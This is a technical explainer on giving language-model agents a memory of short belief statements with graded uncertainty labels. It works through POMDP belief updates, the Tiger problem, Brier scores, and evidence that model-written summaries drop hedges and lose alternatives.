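# Belief Statements with Uncertainty Labels as a Representation of Hidden State for Language-Model Agents

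## Hidden states, belief distributions and what an agent must remember

A belief statement is a short natural-language claim about one aspect of an environment, paired with an estimative label, which is a word for how likely the claim is, taken from a fixed, graded vocabulary. An example is "The brass key is in the kitchen: probable". A language-model agent (a program that repeatedly calls a large language model and carries out the actions the model proposes) can keep a list of such statements as its memory. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do this in text adventure games, using seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". The list replaces the full record of what the agent has seen and done, or a free-form prose summary that the agent rewrites at each step.

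An agent often cannot directly observe some of the facts that matter to its task. These facts make up the hidden state. For example, a robot in an office building may not know which of several similar-looking junctions it is at, and a software agent may not know which of two files contains a bug. In the 1960s, control theorists worked out that to act well without seeing the state, an agent has to remember a probability for each state that is still possible.

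### Partially observable Markov decision processes

The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, pictured it as a frog jumping between lily pads in fog. The frog is unsure which pad it is on, but it can gather information before it jumps. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP by six components:

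- S, a finite set of states of the environment
- A, a finite set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s
- Ω, a finite set of observations
- O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent receives observation o after action a has led to state s′

The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action, so an agent that could see the state would need no memory. A POMDP agent sees only an observation, and several states can produce the same observation. If it reacted only to the latest observation, it would do the same thing at every junction that looked the same.

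The model treats actions that gather information like any other actions. Stopping to ask for directions takes time and yields information. Driving forward does too, for example when the robot hits a wall and learns that it was in a dead end. A good policy weighs an action's reward, the change it makes and the information it yields together.

Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into two parts. A state estimator maintains an estimate of the current state, and a policy uses that estimate to choose the action. Singh and colleagues keep this division and use a language model for each part.

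### The belief distribution and its update

The state estimator maintains a belief distribution, b, which assigns each state s a probability b(s) given everything the agent has seen and done. The probabilities add up to 1. After each action and observation the estimator computes a new distribution b′ in two steps, for which Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, give separate formulas. In the notation above, the prediction step is

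b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

and the correction step is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · b̄(s′) / Σₓ O(x, a, o) · b̄(x)

At each step, prediction shifts probability toward the states the action is likely to have led to. Correction then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each state's probability by how likely the observation is in that state, then divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

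Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east, with a goal in cell 3. The agent recognises the goal when it stands there, but the other three cells look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way, and a move into an end wall leaves it in place. The agent starts with equal probability in each non-goal cell, tries to go east twice, and does not see the goal after either move.

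| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| First move east, prediction only | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Correction: no goal seen | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Second move east, no goal seen | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, although every observation so far has looked the same. All of that knowledge comes from the prediction step, because "No goal here" fits cells 1, 2 and 4 equally well and correction alone would keep their probabilities at one third each. Prediction is easy to leave out in practice. Chattopadhayay and Halder report that an earlier version of their own algorithm omitted it, which gives wrong probabilities whenever an action can change the state.

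The belief distribution is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the history that allows decisions as good as the full history would. Under the Markov property, the probabilities of future events depend only on the present state and the agent's future actions. The history is therefore useful only for what it reveals about the present state, and the belief distribution contains all of that information. If two histories lead to the same distribution, any given plan has the same chances of each future observation and reward after either one, so the same plan is best for both. The agent can discard the history because the next update needs only the old distribution, the action and the new observation.

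Monahan credits Striebel with proving this for a wide class of control problems, at about the time Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and Aoki formulated POMDPs with a fixed number of steps. Planning this way is harder because the agent must plan over a continuum of probability distributions on the states instead of a finite set of states. A decade later Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, called such a distribution a "hyperstate" and wrote that because of its size nobody had yet solved a realistic problem by this method. Later researchers found approximate methods that can handle problems of useful size.

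### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues also give the field's best-known small example, which Chattopadhayay and Halder have since used to test language-model agents. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other, and each arrangement is equally likely. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the reward door and a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door. It may also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door and a new round begins.

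Suppose the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left. Its probability for "left" rises from 0.5 to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door at once has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should not do it, even though the tiger is very probably on the left. Now suppose it listens again and hears the same thing. The probability becomes

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

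and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening on the right breaks even where 10p = 100(1 − p), which gives p = 100/110, or about 0.909. An agent with only one action left should open at a slightly lower figure, 0.90, because its alternative is to pay 1 for a report it can no longer use.

Contradictory reports cancel exactly, so only the lead of one side over the other matters.

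| Lead of one side in reports | Probability that the tiger is there | Expected value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

Over an unlimited series of rounds, the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two. Waiting for a lead of three makes opening safer but delays the next round. With a lead of two, the agent earns about 4.0 per round, after the penalty for listening, and takes 3.7 actions on average. With a lead of three, it earns about 5.2 per round but takes 5.2 actions, so it earns less per action. The required lead depends heavily on how accurate listening is. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut that accuracy from 85% to 65%, the best policy was to wait for a lead of five.

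The example also shows why a point estimate, a single best guess stored without its alternatives or their probabilities, is too little to remember. The best guess is "the tiger is on the left" after both one report and two agreeing reports. The right action has changed from listening to opening, but the agent cannot detect that change from the guess alone. The full history is more than the agent needs, since an agent that has heard "left, right, left, left" is in the same position as one that has heard "left, left".

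### Language-model agents and their growing histories

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message.

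In POMDP terms, the tool calls are actions, their outputs are observations, and the prompt is the history, which grows with every step. Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can process in one call. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust this window. If each step added 1,000 tokens, the prompt at step 200 would hold 200,000, and the program would have sent about 20 million tokens in all. Codex keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one, so the server can reuse its earlier computation. This saves money but doesn't shorten the prompt. Anthropic reports that models recall information from their context less accurately as the context grows, so length is a problem well before the window is full. The decline is gradual, and its steepness varies between models.

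In principle, an agent that reads its whole history isn't missing any information. The belief distribution is a function of the history, so the best policy that reads the history is at least as good as the best one that reads the distribution. Chattopadhayay and Halder accept this, but argue that the problem arises because a language model reads the history as text. The histories "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" lead to the same belief distribution, but they are different strings, and a model may choose different actions after them. The model also has to weigh all the evidence again at each call, because the agent loop doesn't pass a probability distribution from one call to the next.

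Giving the model the computed belief distribution instead would require a list of all the states, which Kaelbling and colleagues name as a weakness of their methods. The computation takes one line of arithmetic for the Tiger problem, but a text game in which ten objects may each be in any of eight rooms has 8¹⁰ possible arrangements, more than a billion, and doors that may be locked add more states. This count also assumes that the agent knows which objects and rooms exist. An agent that has just entered an unfamiliar house cannot assign a probability to "the key is in the cellar" until it has some reason to think of a cellar. It usually lacks the transition and observation probabilities as well, so it could not apply the two update formulas even if it had the full list of states. Singh and colleagues start from the difficulty that there is no clear way to write down a distribution over the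 states of an open-ended world described in text. Separate claims about separate aspects of the world don't require a complete list of states, but they no longer give a full distribution.

### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent that labels claims with probabilities, or with words that stand for them, can be too confident or not confident enough. Weather forecasters developed the usual tests for this. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecasting method calibrated if events it gives probability p happen with frequency p. Of all the claims a calibrated agent puts at 70%, about 70% turn out to be true. Calibration is a property of many claims together, so a single outcome cannot confirm or refute a figure of 70%.

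The Brier score, which goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, does give a number for each claim. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for true and 0 for false, averaged over the claims. Lower is better. Suppose an agent in a text game states three probabilities:

| Claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
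|---|---|---|---|
| The key is in the kitchen | 0.9 | true (1) | 0.01 |
| The chest is locked | 0.7 | true (1) | 0.09 |
| The cellar door is open | 0.2 | false (0) | 0.04 |

The Brier score is 0.14/3, or about 0.047. If the agent had put the cellar door at 0.8, the last entry would have been 0.64 and the score about 0.247. An agent that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, so one confident mistake among three claims removes almost all the advantage that the two good answers give over that agent.

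Exaggerating confidence worsens an agent's score on average. If a claim's true probability is q and the agent states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Statisticians call such a score proper.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. Imagine 100 boxes, 30 of which contain a coin. An agent that says "30%" of every box is perfectly calibrated, but its statements don't help anyone decide which box to open. A second agent has looked for clues. It gives 20 boxes a probability of 0.9, and 18 of them contain a coin. It gives the other 80 a probability of 0.15, and 12 of them contain a coin. This agent is also perfectly calibrated, and it is far more informative. Its Brier score is 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the first agent (lower is better). In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting,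 Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) propose that forecasters make their predictions as sharp, or narrow, as possible while staying calibrated.

The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so zero is ideal. Resolution measures how far the outcomes in each group of forecasts depart from the overall base rate, and uncertainty depends only on the base rate. For the boxes, uncertainty is 0.21 and reliability is zero for both agents, so the second agent's whole advantage comes from its resolution of 0.09. Kolassa works through an example with 64 forecasts, 30 of which came true. Uncertainty is 0.249, reliability adds 0.012 and resolution subtracts 0.061, which gives a Brier score of 0.199 (the parts are rounded). Those forecasts are close to calibrated, but they score only 0.05 better than always forecasting the base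 rate would.

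## What free-form summaries lose

A free-form summary is the simplest way to stop an agent's prompt from growing, because the program can discard the record that the summary replaces. Singh and colleagues argue that a summary throws away the agent's uncertainty, and that prose runs separate facts together, which makes any one of them hard to find. A summary could have either fault without the other.

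### The argument from lost uncertainty

The argument has three steps:

1. The right action can depend on the whole belief distribution, not just on the most probable state.
2. A prose summary records one value for each fact.
3. The alternatives and their probabilities are therefore missing from the summary, and an agent that has discarded its history cannot work them out again.

The Tiger problem already establishes step 1, since the best guess there stays the same while the right action changes. Step 3 follows from step 2 once the history is gone. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents (2026)* puts this in general terms. An agent that reads only a memory m can do no better than average over all the histories h that might have produced it:

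P(s | m) = Σₕ P(h | m) · P(s | h)

Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem writes "The tiger is on the left" both after one report of "left" and after two, and that the two histories are equally common. The probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85 after one report and 0.97 after two, which averages to 0.91. Opening the right-hand door is worth −6.5 in the first case and +6.7 in the second, which averages to about +0.1. An agent with the full history would listen again in the first case and open the door in the second, but an agent with only the summary has to treat both cases alike. It also cannot update properly if the next report is "right". The probability of "left" should then fall to 0.5 after one earlier report and to 0.85 after two, and the agent cannot tell from the summary which probability is correct.

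The loss can also persist because it changes what the agent does next. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stores "API X failed" and becomes less likely to try that software service again, so it may never see evidence that the service now works.

Step 2 is the doubtful one. Singh and colleagues assert that several existing systems reduce the distribution to "a single maximum-likelihood estimate", meaning only the most probable value. But ordinary English can express doubt. For example, "The key is probably in the kitchen but may be in the cellar" keeps both possibilities and gives a rough weight to each. If summaries lose uncertainty, the cause may be how models tend to write them.

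### The argument from lost structure

Singh and colleagues point out that a free-form summary has no boundaries between facts, so the policy model has to search a passage that gets longer and denser as the episode goes on. Summaries are also harder to update. If a summary includes "after taking the lamp from the shed, the agent went through the unlocked cellar door to the chest" and the cellar door later locks, the model has to notice that the clause is out of date and rewrite the sentence around it, whereas in a list with one line per fact it would replace one line.

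Free-form summaries also carry errors forward, because the agent writes each new summary from the previous one and no longer has the observation that would have exposed the mistake. A list of labelled claims has the same problem. Separate entries make a wrong claim easier to replace once the agent knows it is wrong, but they don't restore the lost observation.

### Three ways to replace the history

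The systems that Singh and colleagues criticise differ considerably in what they keep. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) train a model to write an "internal state" at each turn, which mixes notes on what it has learned with reasoning about what to do next. The model then issues a search query or gives a final answer. After a search, it combines the old internal state, the query and the results into a new state, and the program deletes the old ones. The prompt therefore stays roughly the same size however long the task runs.

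MEM1 uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to teach a model what to keep. The model is rewarded only for succeeding at the task. It has to carry useful facts forward to succeed, but it gets no separate reward for recording its confidence in them.

*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) replaces the episode summary with a memory made up of the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried in that stage, the actions now available and the observations the model chose to save. At each step, the model predicts in a single call whether to save the latest observation, what stage it has reached and what to do next. This agent completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments, a 23.9% improvement on the best earlier agents that read the full history.

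The criticism that summaries collapse a distribution only partly applies to PABU. Jiang and colleagues say that their belief state is not a probabilistic estimate of the hidden state. It includes a single value for the current stage, but it also includes saved observations, from which a model can judge how likely each possibility is. In the Tiger problem, an agent that saved both reports would have lost nothing, while one that saved only the latest would be in the same position as the summary writer.

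In *ABBEL*, short for "Acting through Belief Bottlenecks Expressed in Language", Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) separate the notes from the reasoning by calling the model twice per step. In the first call, the model receives the task instructions, its previous belief, its last action and the resulting observation, and writes a new belief. In the second, it receives only the instructions and the new belief, and chooses an action. The prompt includes a warning that the model will not see the history again, but specifies no format for the belief or vocabulary for uncertainty.

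In one game of Wordle, for instance, the secret word was GUARD and the model DeepSeek R1 guessed STARE. R1 updated its belief by adding S, T and E to its excluded letters and recording A as the third letter and R as the fourth, so it could then discard the guess itself.

### How agents perform on summaries alone

Lidayan and colleagues tested this loop, without any training, on six text environments:

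| Environment | Maximum steps | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Murder Mystery | 20 | 3 suspects |
| Customer Service | 20 | about 100 faulty parts |
| Twenty Questions | 20 | about 1,000 things |
| Guess My City | 20 | about 1,000 cities |
| Wordle | 6 | 2,315 words |
| Mastermind | 12 | 10,000 four-digit codes |

They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3, which newer models have since overtaken, on 40 tasks per environment. Each model also played with its full history. In a third condition, called belief prompting, the model wrote a belief at each step but kept the history. This condition separates the effect of writing a belief from the effect of losing the history.

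In most environments, Gemini did at least as well with ABBEL as with its full history. Its success rate fell slightly in Mastermind but rose considerably in Murder Mystery, because the full-history agent tended to keep collecting clues until it ran out of steps. ABBEL generally lowered the DeepSeek models' success rates more, except in Twenty Questions. They struggled most in Customer Service and Murder Mystery, where observations are free-form sentences and it is hard to tell which details will matter later. With 40 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so only large differences mean much.

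Belief prompting by itself rarely did better than giving the model the plain full history, and sometimes did much worse. R1 often did not use the belief it had just written and worked everything out again from the history.

Some of ABBEL's failures came from agents not updating their beliefs when they should have. A customer's reply of "I'm not sure" gives information about what the customer doesn't know, but an agent might leave its belief unchanged and repeat the same action. With the full history, it could see that it had already tried that action. PABU's list of attempted actions guards against this failure.

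Other agents made reasoning errors, such as assuming that a Mastermind code could not repeat a digit, and copied them from one belief to the next. A later observation sometimes contradicted the error and let the agent recover, but by then the agent had wasted turns it might need.

The models' updates also included events that had never happened. In one Mastermind game the code was 4518, and R1's belief had narrowed the possibilities to twelve codes. It guessed 4517 and learned that exactly three digits were correct and in place. Of the twelve codes, 4518, 4527 and 4537 fit that reply. But while updating its belief, R1 used feedback from an earlier guess it had never made to rule out the true code, leaving only 4527 and 4537.

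This belief was short and itemised, with separate lines for excluded digits and possible codes, so disorganised prose did not cause the error. R1 could detect the mistake only by making another guess, and it no longer had the earlier feedback it needed to rebuild the list.

### Do these summaries really collapse to a best guess?

The same example counts against step 2 of the argument, because a belief with twelve possible codes is not a point estimate. If every code is equally likely at the start and the feedback is always accurate, the remaining codes are equally likely. A correct list of them then fully specifies the belief distribution, even without stated probabilities.

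Other beliefs in ABBEL's appendix express uncertainty in words. In a game of Twenty Questions where the answer was a waistcoat, Gemini had written fifteen numbered facts by the fifteenth question. It added that the garment's decoration was "highly likely" to be some kind of embroidery, not pleats, that it had "no longer a single prime candidate", and that its confidence in any specific name was low. In the same game, R1 listed three kinds of bridal top as its main possibilities.

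Both models' summaries nevertheless stated false things as certain. Gemini's recorded "It has short sleeves" as a plain fact, and R1's marked as "confirmed" that the garment was a strapless bridal piece. The summaries expressed uncertainty about the final answer but not about the clues that led to it, so nothing prompted the agent to recheck those clues.

The criticism applies better to a small model that Lidayan and colleagues trained to answer many questions by searching documents. One of its beliefs states that James Madison was the fourth US president and then lists the questions still to answer. Everything in that belief is either known or unknown, with no intermediate degree of confidence. Another model, trained to write shorter beliefs, also left out the list of unanswered questions. Its sample belief contains two unqualified statements. One compares a building at 110 West 7th Street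 with one at 888 7th Avenue, although the question asked about 200 West Street.

MEM1's format doesn't prevent such mistakes either. Lidayan and colleagues trained their own copy of MEM1 and show an internal state in which the model uses two films' release years to infer which director is older. It picks the director whose film it says came out a year later. The model included this reasoning in its memory, so a later step could in principle catch the error, but it expressed no doubt about the conclusion.

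The phrase "a single maximum-likelihood estimate" is therefore too strong to describe all such summaries. The sample beliefs often preserve alternatives, though they seldom indicate how likely each one is. A handful of printed examples cannot show how common each pattern is. Singh and colleagues' comparison with a summarising agent cannot show this either. That agent scored far lower, but it also used a summariser that they did not train.

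### Training the summaries

Lidayan and colleagues then tested whether training could improve the beliefs, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is far smaller than the three models above. Their first task was Combination Lock, a game similar to Wordle with three-character codes. A program can calculate exactly which characters remain possible in each position. They rewarded the model for finding the code and added a separate reward for accurate beliefs, which they call belief grading. Another language model converted each belief into lists of possible characters, and the belief earned 1 point if the lists matched the calculated ones exactly and 0 otherwise. Grading stopped after the first wrong belief in a game so that the model did not lose points repeatedly for carrying one error forward.

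Before training, the ABBEL agents did much worse than agents with the full history. After training with belief grading, they beat the full-history agents' success rate by about 20%. Training without grading still closed most of the gap. This is the best evidence that losing alternatives is a tendency that training can correct, because the grader rewarded the model for keeping exactly the right alternatives and the model learned to do so in prose. The task is favourable, though, because its feedback is never wrong, so the model never had to express that one possibility was more likely than another.

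For the search task, they trained on pairs of questions and tested on as many as sixteen at once. Some agents also received a small penalty based on the length of their longest belief. The table gives averages over three training runs, with peak tokens as the measure of memory use:

| Agent | Correct answers out of 2 | Correct answers out of 16 | Peak tokens, 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.80 | 3.63 | 9,613 |
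| MEM1 | 0.75 | 2.47 | 1,086 |
| ABBEL | 0.73 | 3.44 | 1,039 |
| ABBEL with length penalty | 0.67 | 3.45 | 729 |

With sixteen questions, ABBEL performed nearly as well as the full-history agent while using about a ninth of the tokens. The length penalty cut token use by a further 30% without reducing correct answers, even though it led the model to stop listing what it did not know. The agent can do without that list in this task because the questions stay in its instructions, so it can see which ones its belief leaves unanswered. An agent searching an unfamiliar house has no comparable list of rooms, so it needs to record that it hasn't searched the cellar.

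In a programming task where the agent questions a simulated user before writing code, the correct belief can't be calculated, so Lidayan and colleagues graded each belief by how well it helped the model predict the latest observation. After 50 training steps, ABBEL agents trained with this grading passed 46% of hidden tests, compared with 38% without it and 45% for agents with the full history. By step 100, the full-history agents passed 53%, while ABBEL agents passed about 46% with or without the grading. This grading encourages the model to keep information, but it doesn't measure whether the model's confidence matches the evidence.

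### How often models drop hedges

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) measures the habit more directly by counting how many hedges remain after models summarise or rewrite a text. The researchers collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 pairs of a medical finding and a phrase such as "likely", "cannot exclude" or "no evidence of", and sorted the phrases into five levels of certainty. Three models, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, then summarised each document for another clinician or rewrote it for a patient.

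The clinicians' summaries left out about half of the findings. Of the findings they kept, only 43% to 46% retained their original level of certainty, while 38% to 42% became definite statements, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". About 2% became less certain. An explicit instruction to preserve hedges raised the share that retained their original certainty to between 56% and 63%. The patient versions were worse on every measure of preservation.

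About a third of the phrases behind these percentages were plain denials rather than hedges, and the automatic method that picked out the phrases was right only 82% of the time in a manual check. Even so, the errors were one-sided, which is hard to explain as noise. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the level of certainty expressed in short passages, it was right 78% of the time. It could therefore usually recognise a hedge, but it did not reliably preserve hedges when summarising.

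An agent may rewrite its summary dozens of times. If each rewrite independently kept 63% of the certainty levels, fewer than a tenth would remain after five rewrites. Real losses may compound more slowly, because a hedge that survives one rewrite may be more likely to survive the next.

*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes the same drift in products that extract "facts" from conversations and store them. In one case, a memory system called mem0 turned a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion into the statement that Alice's clearance was "admin", and an agent then granted access based on that statement. The agent no longer had the original remark, so it could not tell how weak the evidence was.

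*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), the best-known study of exaggeration in model-written summaries, examines whether summaries broaden a paper's conclusions, for example from the patients in a trial to patients in general. The study tested ten models on almost 5,000 summaries and found inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. Asking for accuracy doubled the rate of overgeneralisation, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. Du and colleagues' instruction helped, perhaps because it specifically mentioned hedges. Dropping a qualifier about scope loses uncertainty even though the qualifier is not a probability, as when an agent turns "the two doors I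 tried were locked" into "the doors are locked".

Shortening a text can remove some kinds of hedge more than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos made conversational hedges rarer, while formal ones held steady or became slightly more common. Any gain in formal hedges was smaller than the loss of conversational ones, so the shortened transcripts expressed less doubt overall.

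One explanation for such losses, from *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), is that methods for compressing an agent's memory aim to keep whatever helps to reconstruct an answer, and this aim doesn't protect a claim's degree of certainty. A compressor can therefore remove a hedge inside a sentence like any other expendable word. On this account, the problem is storing uncertainty inside the remembered sentence, and a separate label required for every claim would be harder to drop by accident.

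## How belief statements are written and updated

Agent-BRACE, an agent by Singh and colleagues, keeps its memory as a list of bullet points, each of which must contain exactly one uncertainty label. It rewrites the whole list after every observation and keeps no other memory.

### The loop

Each step of a game has three parts:

1. The belief model receives the goal, the previous list and the latest observation, and writes a new list.
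2. The policy model receives the goal, the new list and the same observation, and chooses an action.
3. The game carries out the action and returns the next observation.

Neither model receives the history. Singh and colleagues also limit the belief model's output to 1,024 tokens, so the prompts stay about the same size no matter how long the game lasts.

The belief model's prompt has no field for the agent's last action, although the exact update of a belief distribution needs it. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) and ABBEL all include the action in their updates. Leaving it out often does no harm, because the game's reply tends to name the action ("You open plain door"). But when the agent moves, the reply may not name the direction. Suppose the old list places the agent in a corridor with exits to the north, east and west, and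 the next observation begins "You are now in the kitchen". The belief model can tell which exit leads to the kitchen only if the kitchen's description indicates it.

### What a bullet may contain

Each bullet is an ordinary sentence that includes the label, such as "The key is *probably* still in the living room", and should cover one distinct fact. The prompt forbids percentages, structured data formats, plans, intentions and recommended commands. Unlike MEM1, Agent-BRACE leaves every decision to the policy model.

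At least one bullet must cover each of these topics:

- the agent's current location
- each known exit and where it leads
- each object that matters to the goal, with its location and state
- what the agent is carrying
- progress toward each sub-goal

These required topics make the belief model record what it doesn't know. If the goal involves a cookbook, for example, the list needs a bullet about the cookbook even before the agent has seen it. But Singh and colleagues wrote the topics by hand for games with rooms and objects, so an agent that repairs software would need different ones. They also tested a general version of the prompt with no required topics.

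### The seven labels

The prompt defines each label by the kind of evidence behind the claim:

| Label | When to use it |
|---|---|
| confirmed (or certain) | The agent observed it this turn |
| almost certain | The agent observed it earlier, and nothing has contradicted it since |
| probable | It follows from the structure of the goal or from a strong pattern |
| possible | The agent hasn't visited yet, but the context gives some reason to believe it |
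| unlikely | The agent has visited nearby rooms and found no support for it |
| doubtful | There is evidence against it |
| unknown | There is no evidence |

A reader can check some labels individually. For example, a fact labelled "confirmed" should appear in that turn's observation. A reader can't check a "70%" label on a single claim this way.

However, the definitions don't consistently order the labels by probability. "Unknown" is ranked last, below "doubtful", but having no evidence about a claim is different from having evidence against it. The definitions of "possible" and "unlikely" refer to rooms the agent has or hasn't visited, so they don't clearly apply to a claim such as "The chest is locked". The general version of the prompt doesn't mention rooms and defines "possible" as no direct evidence either way, which is hard to tell apart from "unknown".

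### The rules for revising the list

When an observation confirms a bullet, the belief model upgrades it to "confirmed". When a direct observation contradicts a bullet, the model must replace it at once. In the general version, the model should also lower a claim's label if the agent expected to see evidence for it and didn't. The game version has no such rule, although its definition of "unlikely" has much the same effect.

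These rules are much coarser than Bayes' rule. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, and the agent searches the kitchen and finds nothing. Bayes' rule raises the probability of each other room from 1/4 to 1/3. Under the prompt's rules, the belief model replaces the bullet about the kitchen, but the rules don't require it to raise the likelihood of the other three rooms.

The replacement rule also works only if the belief model notices the contradiction. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) study cases where new information makes an old memory invalid without negating it. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan a bicycle commute. The researchers used a language model to generate 400 such scenarios, had human experts review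 and edit them, and hid them in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. The best model they tested answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, though newer models have since done better. Agent-BRACE may also do better than that, because comparing one observation with a short list of beliefs is easier than finding two remarks in a long chat.

Games produce the same kind of conflict. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the program that generates most of Singh and colleagues' games, mentions a trapdoor in the classic game Zork that locks behind the player. An agent that has gone through it may still have a bullet that lists the trapdoor as the way back, and that bullet is now false even if no observation mentions the route.

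### What counts as one claim

Singh and colleagues call their claims "atomic", meaning that each covers a single fact. The idea goes back to the philosopher Bertrand Russell. He held that an atomic proposition attributes a quality to one thing or a relation to several, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Logical Atomism*. More complex propositions combine atomic ones using "and", "or" and "not". Researchers who check model-written text against sources have borrowed the term, but *Molecular Facts* (2024) notes that they seldom define it rigorously. For example, "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" could count as one fact, or as three about the medal, the event and the date.

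*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) splits the false sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic" into four claims, so that a checker can accept "mathematician" and reject "French". Splitting conjunctions also avoids ambiguity about what an uncertainty label applies to. "The key and the lamp are probably in the kitchen" could mean that each object is probably there, or that both are probably there at the same time, which is a stronger claim.

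Splitting can also go too far. In its instructions for storing facts, *PACE* (2026) treats "atomic" as one indivisible unit of knowledge, not the shortest possible piece of text. For a labelled list, a workable test is to split a bullet only if its parts could ever need different labels. "I am carrying a sliced yellow potato" can stay whole if the agent can see all of these properties at once. Two unexplored exits need separate bullets because the agent may soon learn where one leads but not the other. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the belief model writes separate bullets for a corridor's north and west exits, then merges them one step later into a single bullet with one label.

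How facts are divided into statements affects any score based on the share of claims that are true. Suppose a list places a key, a lamp and a rope in the kitchen, but the rope is elsewhere. A single bullet covering all three objects scores 0 out of 1, while three separate bullets score 2 out of 3. Wanner and colleagues ran several splitting methods on the same model-written biographies. For each biography, one method produced an average of 20.0 claims that matched the original text, and another produced 42.3.

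**Relations.** "The brass key opens the chest" is one claim about two objects. Separate bullets about each object would lose the fact that the key fits the chest. Russell argued that some relations can't be reduced to qualities of the separate things. If one man is taller than another, for example, giving each man's height still leaves a relation between the two heights. TextWorld also treats the match between a key and its lock as one fact, which *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) lists as match(key, door or container). An agent can sometimes guess the match, because in Côté and colleagues' games the adjectives of a key and its lock always agree. "The red key opens the red chest" could therefore be labeled "probable" before the agent has tried the key.

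A labelled list needs negated claims such as "The key is not in the kitchen", because none of the seven labels means "certainly false". The closest label, "doubtful", is much weaker than what an agent knows after searching a room thoroughly. One of the prompt's own example bullets calls a couch "ruled out" from a bedroom, although "ruled out" isn't one of the seven labels. It is better to put the negation in the claim and write "It is confirmed that the couch is not in the bedroom". *TriQua* (2026) has a similar rule for splitting text into facts, which keeps "not" with the verb and out of any qualifier. Negated claims do fail a strict test that *Cathoristic logic* (2014) quotes from Russell, under which an atomic sentence contains "no logical words and no subordinate sentence", because "not" is a logical word.

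Another of the prompt's examples, "I am carrying only the brass key", contains a hidden negation, because it means that the agent has the key and nothing else. Russell thought that all other truths could in theory follow from the true atomic propositions, but only together with the further fact "that they are all". Likewise, a list of the objects the agent is carrying doesn't show that there are no others unless a bullet states this.

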